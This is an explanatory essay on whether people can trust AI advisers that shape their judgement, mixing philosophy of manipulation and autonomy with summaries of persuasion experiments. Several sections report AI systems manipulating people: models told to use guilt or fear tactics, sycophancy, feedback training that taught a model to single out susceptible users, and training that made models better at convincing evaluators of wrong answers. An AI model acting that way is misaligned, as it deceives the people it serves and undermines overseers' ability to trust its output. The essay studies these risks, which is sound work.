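Most of these definitions assume a manipulator with a mind, but it is unclear whether an AI system intends anything. Carroll and others addressed this in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), which examines four possible marks of manipulation: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) explains that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward in training. It has intent if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective, whether or not it thinks like a human.

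An incentive to influence people is, on its own, weak evidence of manipulation. If developers rewarded the governor whenever residents followed its health advice, it would have an incentive to be friendly when recommending tablets, and also to explain clearly what the tablets do. A maths tutor has an incentive to change a pupil's mind and intends to do it, but the pupil has asked for that.

Intent would tell the resident more, but she can't see it in a single message. The restaurant figures might be incomplete because nobody had collected the rest. If the governor gave full figures to cooks the operator had no use for and partial figures to cooks who would make good technicians, that would be strong evidence of intent. Someone would have to compare many residents' messages to find that pattern.

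Covertness is a useful indicator of manipulation, though *Strengthening the EU AI Act* warns that relying on it can sometimes backfire. A regulator who counted only covert influence as manipulation would have to permit any nudge that was disclosed.

If manipulation has to be harmful, the resident can't establish that the governor manipulated her until she knows whether the laboratory was bad for her, which is what she set out to discover. If it doesn't have to be harmful, the governor may have manipulated her in a way that served her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that improves the student's career and critical thinking. The student's life goes better, though the teacher may have wronged her.

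Evidence that an AI governor manipulated a person can't settle whether its guidance serves her. It undermines her justification only for the beliefs that the manipulation produced, though it also gives her good reason to re-examine the governor's other advice.

### Whether a changed value is still her own

The resident may also ask whether her new taste for laboratory work is her own. Philosophers treat this as a question of autonomy, or self-government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes an autonomous person as one directed by desires and considerations that are not simply imposed from outside.

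Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that what matters is how a person's desires fit together. In Whittingham's summary, a person passes Frankfurt's test if her action conforms to her higher-order volitions, her wishes about which desires should move her to act. A smoker who wishes she didn't act on her craving fails when she lights up. The resident passes because she wants to work in the laboratory and is glad that she wants to. But a skilled influencer could make anyone pass by changing both the desire and the wish about it. The operator's governor might first interest the resident in laboratory work and then persuade her that sensible people care about regular hours.

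John Christman therefore looked at how the desire arose. Under his conditions, quoted in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she didn't resist its development when she attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational. Christman later asked whether she would feel alienated from the desire once she reflected on its history. According to a review of his book *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he doesn't require her to be able to give up her commitments, since some people's commitments define them completely.

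To apply Christman's test, someone could show the resident a full record of how the governor chose her job listings. If she were horrified, her taste for the laboratory would fail the test. But she might say that it had worked out well, and the governor could have prepared her to react that way by teaching her that everyone needs steering and that her younger self was naive. The condition about self-reflection gives some protection, because it rules out drugging or exhausting her. But a governor could still encourage her to reflect as often as she liked and supply the material she reflected on.

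Alfred Mele's best-known case shows that tests of a person's present attitudes can miss manipulation. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because she values philosophy above almost everything else. Her colleague Beth is more easygoing. Their dean wants more work from Beth, so he has brainwashers give her Ann's values overnight without her knowledge. Beth wakes up devoted to philosophy, thinks it over and approves. Mele holds that Ann's devotion is autonomous and Beth's is not, although they now have the same values, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's own capacities for controlling her mental life.

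No change to Beth's present attitudes could make her pass, because the test concerns what happened to her. An influencer would have to falsify the record of that history, or work through her reasoning instead of bypassing it. A governor that supplied most of her records might be able to falsify them. The operator's governor worked through the resident's reasoning. She read its listings and drew her own conclusions, so it is much less clear that anyone bypassed her capacities.

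*Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that philosophers should treat autonomy and manipulation separately, because a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous. We would then need experiments to find out whether a manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy. If this is right, the resident can't conclude that her values aren't her own just because she discovers that she was manipulated.

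### Arguments that are persuasive and wrong

A governor might corrupt people's values unintentionally. The computer engineer Wei Dai argued this in 2018 by comparing people with machine-learning systems. An image classifier that labels ordinary photographs correctly may call a panda a gibbon after someone changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call such an image an adversarial example. Classifiers also tend to fail on inputs unlike their training data. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be free of similar weaknesses.

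A well-meaning AI could then find these weaknesses by trying to help. Suppose the resident asks her governor what she should care about most, and it searches through millions of moral arguments for the ones she finds most convincing. Some will convince her because they are right, and others because of a flaw in how she weighs arguments. A wider search may find more of the second kind. The governor might also offer her pleasures she couldn't resist, or change her circumstances so quickly that her values no longer gave sensible answers.

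Dai added that deliberately corrupting people's values is easier than defending them. An attacker can measure success by checking whether the target now accepts the new value or behaves more profitably, so an AI can learn what works by trial and error. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a comparable measure for doing so. People could protect themselves by cutting off all contact with others, but their moral development would suffer.

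One AI safety researcher replied that the comparison was weaker than it looked. People can reason explicitly and know the limits of their knowledge, so they should often notice when something is trying to exploit their intuitions. Explicit reasoning has also worked well in environments very unlike the one humans evolved in. Dai agreed that explicit reasoning might eventually reach the right answer, given enough time and friendly people to talk to, but he thought it often went wrong before then. He considered a persuasive bad argument to be an adversarial example for explicit reasoning.

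Intuition might catch some of these errors. Another participant in the discussion imagined a grand theory of society that called for killing a class of people to bring about a golden age, and trusted his intuition that it was wrong. Dai accepted that intuition and reasoning can check each other, because people feel confused when the two disagree. The check fails if both are wrong in the same direction, as when someone reasons towards what she already wants to believe. He also doubted that intuition could help with questions far from ordinary experience, such as whether it is wrong to switch off a computer game in which apparently sentient creatures have evolved.

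A different objection was that human values can't be mistaken in the way a classifier can. A classifier that labels a panda a gibbon is wrong, but if the resident's values are the standard, there may be nothing for them to get wrong. This is a problem for anyone who thinks well-being consists only in getting what one currently wants. It is less of a problem if her values include a wish to be persuaded only by sound arguments, because a trick could then violate her values while changing them.

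The advantage of attack over defence probably depends on the subject. Other people can check answers about leases or medicines, so a trainer can measure how well someone resists false arguments about them and could use the results to train a defence. There is no agreed answer to how much a career is worth compared with regular hours, which is the question on which the resident changed most.

### Legitimate changes of value

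People's values change throughout their lives, and many of the changes are welcome. Ammann (2023) argues in *Premise one* that values are malleable. Her series *The Value Change Problem* concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. Whether a change is legitimate depends on how it came about, not on what the new value is.

Ammann illustrates this with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening until he enjoys it. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley had no view about jazz until a recommendation system suggested one video after another. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate, because Daniel directed the process himself and could have slowed,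 stopped or redirected it. Finley's case falls somewhere in between.

This test could settle part of the dispute between the cook and the technician, since they might at least agree on whether the cook could have turned back. The resident is closest to Finley. She never suspected that she was missing something in laboratories, and she could have ignored the governor at any time. But the operator's governor gradually removed her wish to turn back, so an influencer could get someone through this test too if it covered only whether the person was able to turn back.

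One reader objected that a change might be impossible to interrupt and still be one that a person would welcome both before and after it, like crossing a hanging bridge that is dangerous to stop on halfway. Ammann acknowledged that the objection had merit but was wary of relying on what someone would want under ideal conditions, since nobody knows what that is. She accepted that her test would sometimes forbid good changes, and described self-determination as a starting point, not a complete account.

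### Guidance that makes her a better judge

Shaping the resident's judgement could also make her harder to mislead. Suppose the governor spends a year teaching her to read leases, and a housing lawyer with no connection to it tests her before and after. Each test uses forty unfamiliar leases, half of which contain a bad clause, and she works without the governor's help. The figures below are invented.

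| | Sound leases she accepts | Bad leases she accepts | Likelihood ratio of her approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lessons | 16 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 2 |
| After good lessons | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 9 |
| After lessons that only made her suspicious | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 1 |

After good lessons, a resident's approval of a lease is much stronger evidence that the lease is sound. If the lessons had only made her suspicious, she would catch just as many bad leases, but her approval would not be evidence that a lease is sound. Counting only the errors she caught would not reveal this difference. The lawyer should also test residents who had no lessons, in case a year of renting taught them as much.

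The lawyer could then include some bad leases among the governor's own recommendations. If the resident caught these as often as she caught bad leases from strangers, the governor would have taught her to judge its advice as well as other people's. If she caught only the strangers' bad leases, she would have learned how to check a lease, but also to stop checking when the governor had recommended the flat.

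Even a perfect score wouldn't show that she could judge every kind of guidance. The operator earns its money from filling laboratory jobs, so it could make her an expert on leases without losing income, while leaving her easy to mislead about work.

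## What experiments show about AI influence on judgement

An operator that wanted to mislead the resident about work would need a governor that could change her mind. Researchers have recently run large experiments on how far AI systems can change what people believe and choose, mostly in a single conversation. The results bear on premise 2, that the governor shapes her judgement, and on premise 3, that her judgement, once shaped this way, might approve the guidance whether or not it serves her. Nobody has run an experiment on an actual AI governor, or followed people through years of guidance from one system.

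### Changing beliefs and choices

In 2021, an AI debating system could not match professional debaters, and a 2023 review of the research found that AI was on average no more persuasive than people. More recent systems are much more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six models from four companies with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI system about something other than politics.

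The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Afterwards, people who had talked to an AI system agreed with the proposal about 13 points more than the control group did. Every group of human persuaders had a smaller effect.

| Human persuaders | Points gained over control | AI systems' lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
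| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. Among people who began opposed to a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent, depending on the group, after talking to a human.

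The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they can say. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, their lead over the debaters disappeared. Coaching the debaters helped much less. Forty-three of them spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, and they improved by one point, which could have been chance. The resident could make a governor less persuasive by insisting on short, slow answers, but the governor might still persuade her about as well as a champion debater.

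The slower AI systems also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 is a perfect match). Inaccurate claims were linked as strongly as accurate ones to people feeling they had learned a lot.

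This supports premise 3 because it suggests that people can be equally satisfied with a conversation whether or not what they heard was true. The support is limited because an automated fact-checker judged the claims, and the researchers did not assign some persuaders to be truthful and others to be inaccurate. Other experiments also support the premise. Hackenburg and colleagues cite one in which chatbots talked people out of conspiracy theories, with an effect still present two months later, and another in which chatbots talked people into them. A governor that can correct the resident's mistakes may be equally able to introduce new ones.

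In the fourth experiment, each person had a conversation and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence over the control group, and an AI system increased it by about 21 pence. These donations were real but small, and a person persuaded to give 21 pence more may still be hard to persuade to change careers.

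Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments re-rated their proposals, five to ten months after the conversation. The AI systems' effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating four and a half months later.

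### Steering with and without manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments in which Google DeepMind tested whether telling a model to manipulate people makes it more effective. The 10,101 participants, in Britain, the United States and India, considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. A third of them read cards that favoured one side. Another third talked to the model Gemini 3 Pro, which was told to argue for one side without deceiving anyone or making things up. The rest talked to the same model, but it was told to argue for one side using manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear.

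The table shows how many of the people who started on the opposite side had crossed over by the end.

| Topic | Cards | AI with a side to argue | AI with instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Food supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On investments and public policy, the AI changed more people's minds than the cards did, but instructing it to manipulate them made no reliable difference to how many switched sides. The instructions did make a difference on supplements, where an AI that simply argued its side did no better than the cards. When people already leaned towards the supplement it was promoting, it strengthened their preference less often than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training on health topics may have made its conversation dull, and that the cards may have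 worked unusually well because they looked like reviews from other users.

People's actions changed less than their opinions. In the policy experiments, about 15 per cent of those who talked to the AI gave some of their bonus to a campaign group, compared with 12 per cent of those who read cards, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI had no detectable effect on whether people spent their bonus on a supplement, but it made them more willing to stake an extra bonus on their investment plan. Between 60 and 62 per cent did so after talking to the AI, compared with 52 per cent after reading cards. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so none of these figures is a general rate at which people give way to AI.

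In the policy experiments, instructions to manipulate raised the share of replies containing manipulative tactics from 8.8 to 30.3 per cent but had little effect on how many people changed their minds. An auditor who counted such tactics in a governor's messages would therefore get a poor estimate of how much it was steering people. A governor that used none could still change the resident's opinion a lot just by arguing for the laboratory.

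These experiments compare a one-sided AI with one-sided cards, so they can't show how much worse a biased adviser is than a neutral one. An experiment by Sabour and others comes closer. According to *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), people in that experiment who used an AI agent with a hidden aim of steering them towards harmful options made more harmful decisions than people who used a neutral agent.

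An AI system can also influence people while helping them write. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested mainly arguments for one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, according to 500 independent judges, and so did their answers to a survey straight afterwards.

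*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Its participants accepted only suggestions they agreed with, but they were choosing from ideas that a biased assistant supplied. Although the study was not designed to prove cause and effect, the process it describes closely resembles the resident's experience with the job listings.

### Whether people notice

If the resident could feel herself being steered, she might be able to resist. Rahman, Cowan and Desai studied this in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) with 240 American investors. Each ranked three drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with a chatbot for up to ten minutes, and ranked them again. The researchers chose real companies that people could reasonably rank in any order, and hid their names. They assigned the chatbot one of the six possible rankings in advance, regardless of what the participant thought.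 The chatbot argued for that ranking and presented it as its own judgement.

For half of the participants, the chatbot tied its arguments to their own circumstances, such as their job, age, income, household and values. It might relate a company's steady growth to the years someone had left before retirement. Separately, for half of the participants, it matched its writing style to their personality. This produced four groups of 60, which received tailored arguments, a matching style, both or neither. The facts about the companies and the order of the argument stayed the same throughout.

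Tailored arguments raised the share of people who changed their ranking, from 35 per cent to 59 per cent, and moved their rankings closer to the chatbot's. A matching style raised the share from 41 to 53 per cent, but the increase was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested. In the group with neither tailored arguments nor a matching style, 27 per cent still changed their ranking after talking to the chatbot.

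Participants then rated the chatbot, and those who had heard tailored arguments gave it much the same scores as the others for answer quality, correctness, intelligence, likeability, two kinds of trust and whether they would use it again. The average scores for correctness, for example, were 5.42 and 5.38 out of 7. For most ratings, the researchers could rule out all but a fairly small difference. They were less sure about likeability, on which the chatbot scored slightly lower when it tailored its arguments.

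But people did notice the tailoring. When asked whether the chatbot's advice drew on information about them, those who had heard tailored arguments averaged 5.57 out of 7, compared with 3.39 for the others. They also felt more influenced, averaging 5.20 compared with 4.46, but their rankings still moved. Noticing may have helped some of them to resist a little. The experiment can't rule this out, because the researchers did not control who noticed.

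Disagreeing with the chatbot did little to protect people from its influence either. People whose first ranking was further from the chatbot's judged its advice less correct, yet they moved their rankings further towards the chatbot's. This is partly because they had further to move. As a share of the initial gap, they moved about as much as people who had disagreed less. The resident could likewise doubt that laboratory work was right for her and still drift towards it.

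However, tailoring changed only some of the outcomes. Participants' ratings of how likely they were to invest in each company moved towards the chatbot's ranking by the same amount whether or not it had tailored its arguments. Participants were not investing their own money, and earlier studies of political messages found that tailoring them to a person's profile made them no more persuasive. Because every ranking was defensible, participants who changed their minds had not necessarily made a mistake. Tailoring can also be legitimate, as when a good doctor fits her advice to the patient's age and job. The study is therefore better evidence that an AI system can shape people's judgement than that it can corrupt it.

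The researchers could detect the effect because they had the participants' first rankings. The second rankings and the ordinary ratings would not have suggested anything unusual on their own. If the resident never wrote down what she wanted before the governor advised her, she has no earlier record to compare with what she wants now.

Telling people about the influence does not reliably remove it. Rahman and colleagues review three earlier experiments. In one, researchers told people that an AI system had written a message and tailored it to their personality. In another, they labelled policy arguments as AI-written, and in the third they warned people that a writing assistant was biased. The AI's text still influenced people in all three, as flattery did the simulated users described earlier.

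A resident on guard against pushy advice might miss the kind that changes her beliefs most. Wu and colleagues asked 304 Americans to judge factual claims and opinions on a slider from 0 to 100 per cent. After each judgement, participants read an AI-generated answer and could move the slider again. The answers varied in detail and in how confident they sounded. Detailed answers with a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Highly confident answers also shifted beliefs, but led fewer people to change sides.

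Wu and colleagues measured changes in how strongly people held a belief separately from changes of side. A survey that asked only which side people were on could miss the governor's influence. If the resident was 60 per cent confident that the governor's guidance serves her, and the governor raised that to 90 per cent, she would give her acquaintance the same answer before and after. In many cases, people in the experiment moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misunderstood it. The AI did influence people, but unreliably, at least when it had only one short message to persuade them.

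### Approving of what misleads

A person who doesn't notice an influence might still dislike its results, and her disapproval would then be a useful warning. The Google DeepMind experiments provide some evidence on this, because participants afterwards rated, from 1 to 5, whether the chatbot's main priority had been to help them make the best decision for themselves. In the investment experiments, its actual task was to promote one of the funds. Its average rating was 3.80 when it was told only to promote the fund, and 3.82 when it was also told to manipulate participants. A person's sense that the chatbot was on her side would therefore have been almost no evidence of which version she had used, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

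On public policy, the chatbot with manipulative instructions scored slightly lower on this item than the other version, at 3.50 compared with 3.64. On supplements, participants rated both versions below the middle of the scale, but they rated the manipulative one higher, at 2.99 compared with 2.73, and it also changed more minds. The experiments had no chatbot that was simply trying to help, so they can't show how far an honest adviser would have outscored either version.

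An AI system can win approval more directly by telling users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Rahman and colleagues describe work by Cheng and others in which people became more convinced that they were right after talking to a sycophantic chatbot. They trusted and preferred the chatbot, although its advice made them less inclined to act constructively. Rahman and colleagues also cite a study of financial advice in which people felt more emotional trust in the adviser that gave worse recommendations.

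In an experiment by Genç and others, gloomy chatbots lowered people's mood and their warmth towards a charity. The lower mood predicted larger donations, perhaps because giving offered some relief. So people don't always approve of what influences them. Their approval seems to depend more on how the conversation felt than on what it led them to do, which makes it weak evidence about the quality of the advice.

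Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, looked for similar patterns outside the laboratory, in conversations where people brought their own problems. Its 2026 analysis, *Who's in Charge?*, found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. This was only a correlation, and a conversation with that potential does not always do harm.

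Developers also use such ratings to train models. In a common method, people compare or score a model's answers, and the model is trained to give more answers like those rated highly. In 2024 Wen and others found that this could make a model better at convincing evaluators that its wrong answers were right. The same year Williams and others found that training on user feedback could teach a model to pick out susceptible users and manipulate them while treating other users normally. The users in that study were simulated, but the result resembles the earlier example of Bob, whose approval was easier to win after the system had changed him.

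Later work suggests that the problem is wider than deliberate training on approval. Rahman and colleagues cite evidence that training models to sound warmer makes them more sycophantic and less accurate. Akbulut and colleagues had Gemini talk to simulated users. When its only task was to help the user decide, 1.9 per cent of its replies contained manipulative tactics. When it was given a side to argue, the figure was 22.3 per cent, even though nobody had told it to manipulate. A second AI model identified the manipulative replies, and it agreed only weakly with human experts on a small sample, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the difference is large enough to suggest that an operator could make a governor manipulative just by giving it a goal, such as filling vacancies.

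### From fourteen minutes to three years

The resident has followed the governor's guidance for three years, and no experiment has lasted nearly that long. Most of the studies measured paid participants' opinions within minutes of a conversation on one topic. The only follow-up after several months found that most of the effect on opinions had disappeared.

Repeated conversations could make the effect much larger or only keep it from fading. Suppose a governor talked with a resident about the same question once a month, and each conversation was as persuasive as those in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. If the effect of each conversation faded at a steady rate from 12.9 points to 1.9 over ten months, it would shrink by about 17 per cent a month. If each new conversation only restored the effect to its original size, the resident's opinion would stay about 11 to 13 points from where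 it would otherwise have been. If each added its full effect to what remained of the earlier ones, the total would approach 74 points, which is further than most people could move on a 100-point scale. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

The effects may have faded partly because participants went back to their usual friends, newspapers and arguments. A resident whose governor selects her news and advises her friends would have fewer such influences to go back to, so she may have less help in recovering. Researchers also had to pay participants to discuss a policy for 14 minutes, whereas she has to consult the governor whenever she needs a flat.

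However, people know more about their own lives than about most government policies. The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew little about an issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. In the investment study, less experienced investors felt more influenced by the chatbot, although the differences in what they did were too small to be conclusive. The resident's years in kitchens may have given her some protection against a false picture of a cook's life, but she had no such experience of laboratories.

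To measure premise 3 directly, researchers would have to give some people a governor that served them and others one that did not, wait several years, and compare the two groups' approval rates, which the resident could only guess at in her odds calculation. But as Akbulut and colleagues point out, researchers can't ethically set out to harm participants, which is why they used fictitious supplements and funds. Long-term evidence will probably have to come from comparing people who chose different AI advisers for themselves, and it will be hard to separate the effects of the advice from differences that already existed between those people.

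## Trust that matches trustworthiness

Nobody yet knows how often a governor that fails people still wins their approval. The resident can't be certain that her governor's guidance serves her, but she can try to trust it on each matter about as much as it deserves. Researchers who study how people work with autopilots and other automated systems call this calibrated trust.

### Measuring calibration

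*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person achieve her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, such as taking the flat the agent recommends. Trustworthiness is how well the agent actually serves her goals. A resident whose lease runs out on Friday may rely on a recommendation she doesn't trust, because she has no time to look further.

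Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew trusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. People can also trust a system too little. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit they offered.

The resident could measure her calibration by noting how confident she is in each piece of advice and whether she follows it, then having the advice scored independently. In the invented figures below, she does this for 50 pieces of advice on each of three subjects. She checks the train times against the station clock, a plumber scores the advice on repairs, and a housing lawyer scores the advice on leases.

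| Subject | Her average confidence | Advice she followed | Advice that was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train times | 90% | 98% | 92% |
| Repairs | 50% | 20% | 84% |
| Leases | 88% | 96% | 60% |

Her trust is well calibrated on trains, too low on repairs and too high on leases. Her average confidence across all three is 76 per cent, close to the 79 per cent of advice that was right, so an overall score would hide both mistakes. Lee and See therefore also ask how specific trust is to particular functions of a system, and how finely it separates good performance from bad. If she were 79 per cent confident in everything the governor told her, her average would match its accuracy exactly, but she wouldn't know when to call the lawyer.

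The last column has to come from someone other than the governor, or she would be repeating Roxanne's mistake with the fuel gauge.

Becoming more suspicious in general would not solve the problem. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who were more complacent about automation caught 53 per cent of its failures, while less complacent people caught 19 per cent. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation.

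### Three kinds of guidance

How well anyone can judge the governor's accuracy depends on the subject. If it says the bus to the laboratory takes 25 minutes, the resident knows whether it was right by the time she arrives. A few weeks of commuting would give her a good record of how often claims like this are right.

Health advice takes longer to test. Her monitor soon shows whether the tablets lower her blood pressure, but she takes them to prevent a stroke. Suppose that 10 out of 100 people like her would have a stroke within ten years without the tablets, and 7 with them. If she takes the tablets and has no stroke in that time, she learns almost nothing about whether they work, because that outcome was 93 per cent likely if they do and 90 per cent likely if they don't, a likelihood ratio of about 1.03. A trial with 10,000 people in each group would show the difference clearly, with about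 700 strokes among those taking the tablets and 1,000 among the rest. She can check this advice only if someone collects evidence from other people.

Nothing that happens later will settle whether she is better suited to life as a technician or as a cook. She can look up the hours, the pay and how many restaurants fail, but she still has to decide how much each matters.

A governor's record on one kind of question is good evidence about another when the same ability and the same motives lie behind both answers. A governor that predicts bus times well in one town can probably do so in the next. But the governor can be right about 200 bus journeys without understanding what makes work satisfying, which it would need to advise her about the laboratory. The operator also has no reason to mislead her about buses, since it wants its technicians to arrive on time. Both the serving governor and the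 operator's governor would get the 200 journeys right, so she can't use that record to work out which one she has.

Lee and See distinguish three bases for trust in a system: its performance (what it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why someone built it). The bus times are evidence of performance, but her doubt about the laboratory mainly concerns purpose.

Accurate forecasts of the cook's own wishes don't close this gap, because they could come from understanding her or from influencing her. Suppose the governor had told her that she would stop missing the kitchen within two years, and she did. It may have understood her well, or it may have made the forecast come true by leaving the restaurant out of its plans.

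### Consistently wrong assistants

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people adjust their trust to an assistant's record. In the first three of their four experiments, students answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics, logic and probability, and rated their confidence. They then took advice on five of the questions from an AI assistant, which argued for answers the researchers had chosen in advance. For each student, the assistant was right on all of the first four questions, wrong on all four or, in some experiments, right on two. On the fifth it always disagreed with the student. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did.

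In the third experiment, the fifth question was one that each student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95 per cent. The table shows how many students gave up that answer after talking to the assistant.

| Assistant's record | Students who learned the answers | Students who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Right four times out of four | 67% | 38% |
| Wrong four times out of four | 21% | 48% |

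The students who learned the answers relied much less on the assistant that had always been wrong. Those who didn't learn them seemed to rely on it at least as much as on the one that had always been right (48 against 38 per cent), although the difference could be due to chance. An earlier experiment used a fifth question that students were unsure about. Among those who didn't learn the answers, the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded 89 per cent, and the one that had always been right persuaded 90 per cent.

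These results suggest that people need outside feedback to calibrate their trust. Jones and colleagues point out that such feedback is often slow for advice on diet or careers, hard to interpret when an outcome has many causes, and absent for many personal questions. The resident gets less feedback on the decision that changed her life most than on her other decisions.

Feedback did not protect students from an assistant that earned their trust and then misled them. After they saw it get four answers right, it persuaded two thirds of them to give up a correct answer they had been almost sure of. An AI governor's operator could do the same by giving people accurate bus times for years and slanting only the advice about work.

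A good record also seems to help AI advisers more than human ones. In the fourth experiment, in which everyone received feedback, an AI adviser that had always been right persuaded 90 per cent of people on the last question, compared with 55 per cent for one that had been right half the time. The figures for human advisers were 51 and 45 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

Students also made the opposite mistake and relied on the assistant too little. In their first conversation in the first two experiments, before the assistant had a track record, 16 per cent of those who disagreed with it and were wrong kept their answer, while 57 per cent of those who disagreed with it and were right gave theirs up. Reliance tended to start high and fall only when students saw the assistant make mistakes.

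Seeing those mistakes did not tell the students what caused them. Students who had received feedback from the first experiment's always-wrong assistant rated it about equally likely to be mistaken (5.7 out of 7) and to have been instructed to mislead them (5.9). The resident would have the same difficulty telling an incompetent governor from one that serves the operator. The experiments used short conversations about puzzles, with assistants instructed to be persuasive, so the percentages may not apply to her. But she has even less feedback about her career than the students had about the puzzles.

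### Advice that shares her values

When no event can settle a question, a person might look for an adviser that shares her values. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a questionnaire about their values and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas. In one, they had to choose between attending a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a work presentation. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. The first recommended the option that the participant's values favoured and based its reasons on those values. The second recommended the same option for different reasons. The third appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite option.

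When participants chose which adviser they would ask about a similar dilemma, they picked the last one 40 per cent of the time, the fully matching one 31 per cent and the remaining one 29 per cent. This is encouraging because it suggests that people don't just want an adviser to agree with them. However, the researchers inferred each person's favoured option from the questionnaire, and some participants may have preferred the other option.

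The materials also show that an appeal to a person's values is little evidence that the advice serves them. For every dilemma, the researchers had an AI model argue for each option from each of the two competing values. It could argue from care for a friend that someone should go to her party, or that he should stay at home to avoid overextending himself and straining the friendship. The operator's governor could likewise tell the cook, whether or not the move would serve her, that regular hours in the laboratory would leave her evenings free for her friends.

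Participants were more cautious when an adviser would have more control. They refused all three advisers in 12 per cent of choices about whom to consult, 27 per cent about who should draft a message, and 38 per cent about who should act for them. Their preference for the adviser that shared only their reasons also disappeared. The choices were hypothetical, and the drafting tasks differed from the others. But limiting an adviser's control is a sensible precaution when nobody can measure how good its advice is.

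### Goldman's five sources of evidence

The resident could also ask someone else, such as a careers adviser who thinks she should have opened the restaurant. She would then have to decide whether to believe the adviser or the governor. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson can make such a choice without becoming an expert herself. He listed five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of their expertise, their interests, and their track records. A governor that shapes judgement can weaken all five, though not equally.

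A layperson can seldom check the technical claims in an expert's argument. But if one expert answers every objection and another leaves several unanswered, she may infer that the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies may show only skill in debate. Such replies are an even poorer guide with AI systems, which can out-argue champion debaters partly because they produce so much text so quickly. The resident, who is used to advice that puts health first, might also not think to ask what she would miss about running a kitchen.

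Agreement helps only if the people who agree would have been less likely to do so had the claim been false. Let *H* be the claim that the laboratory suits her, *X* the governor's endorsement of *H*, and *Y* a friend's. Learning of both endorsements multiplies the odds of *H* by:

P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not-*H*) × P(*Y* | *X*, *H*) / P(*Y* | *X*, not-*H*)

The second fraction measures what the friend's agreement adds. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. For them this fraction is 1, so a thousand followers add nothing to the guru's own word. A friend who repeats the governor's view 80 per cent of the time also adds nothing if she is as likely to repeat it when it is false as when it is true. If she would agree 80 per cent of the time when the view was true and 40 per cent when it was false, her agreement would double the odds that the view is true. The more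 a governor guides the resident's friends, the closer this fraction comes to 1.

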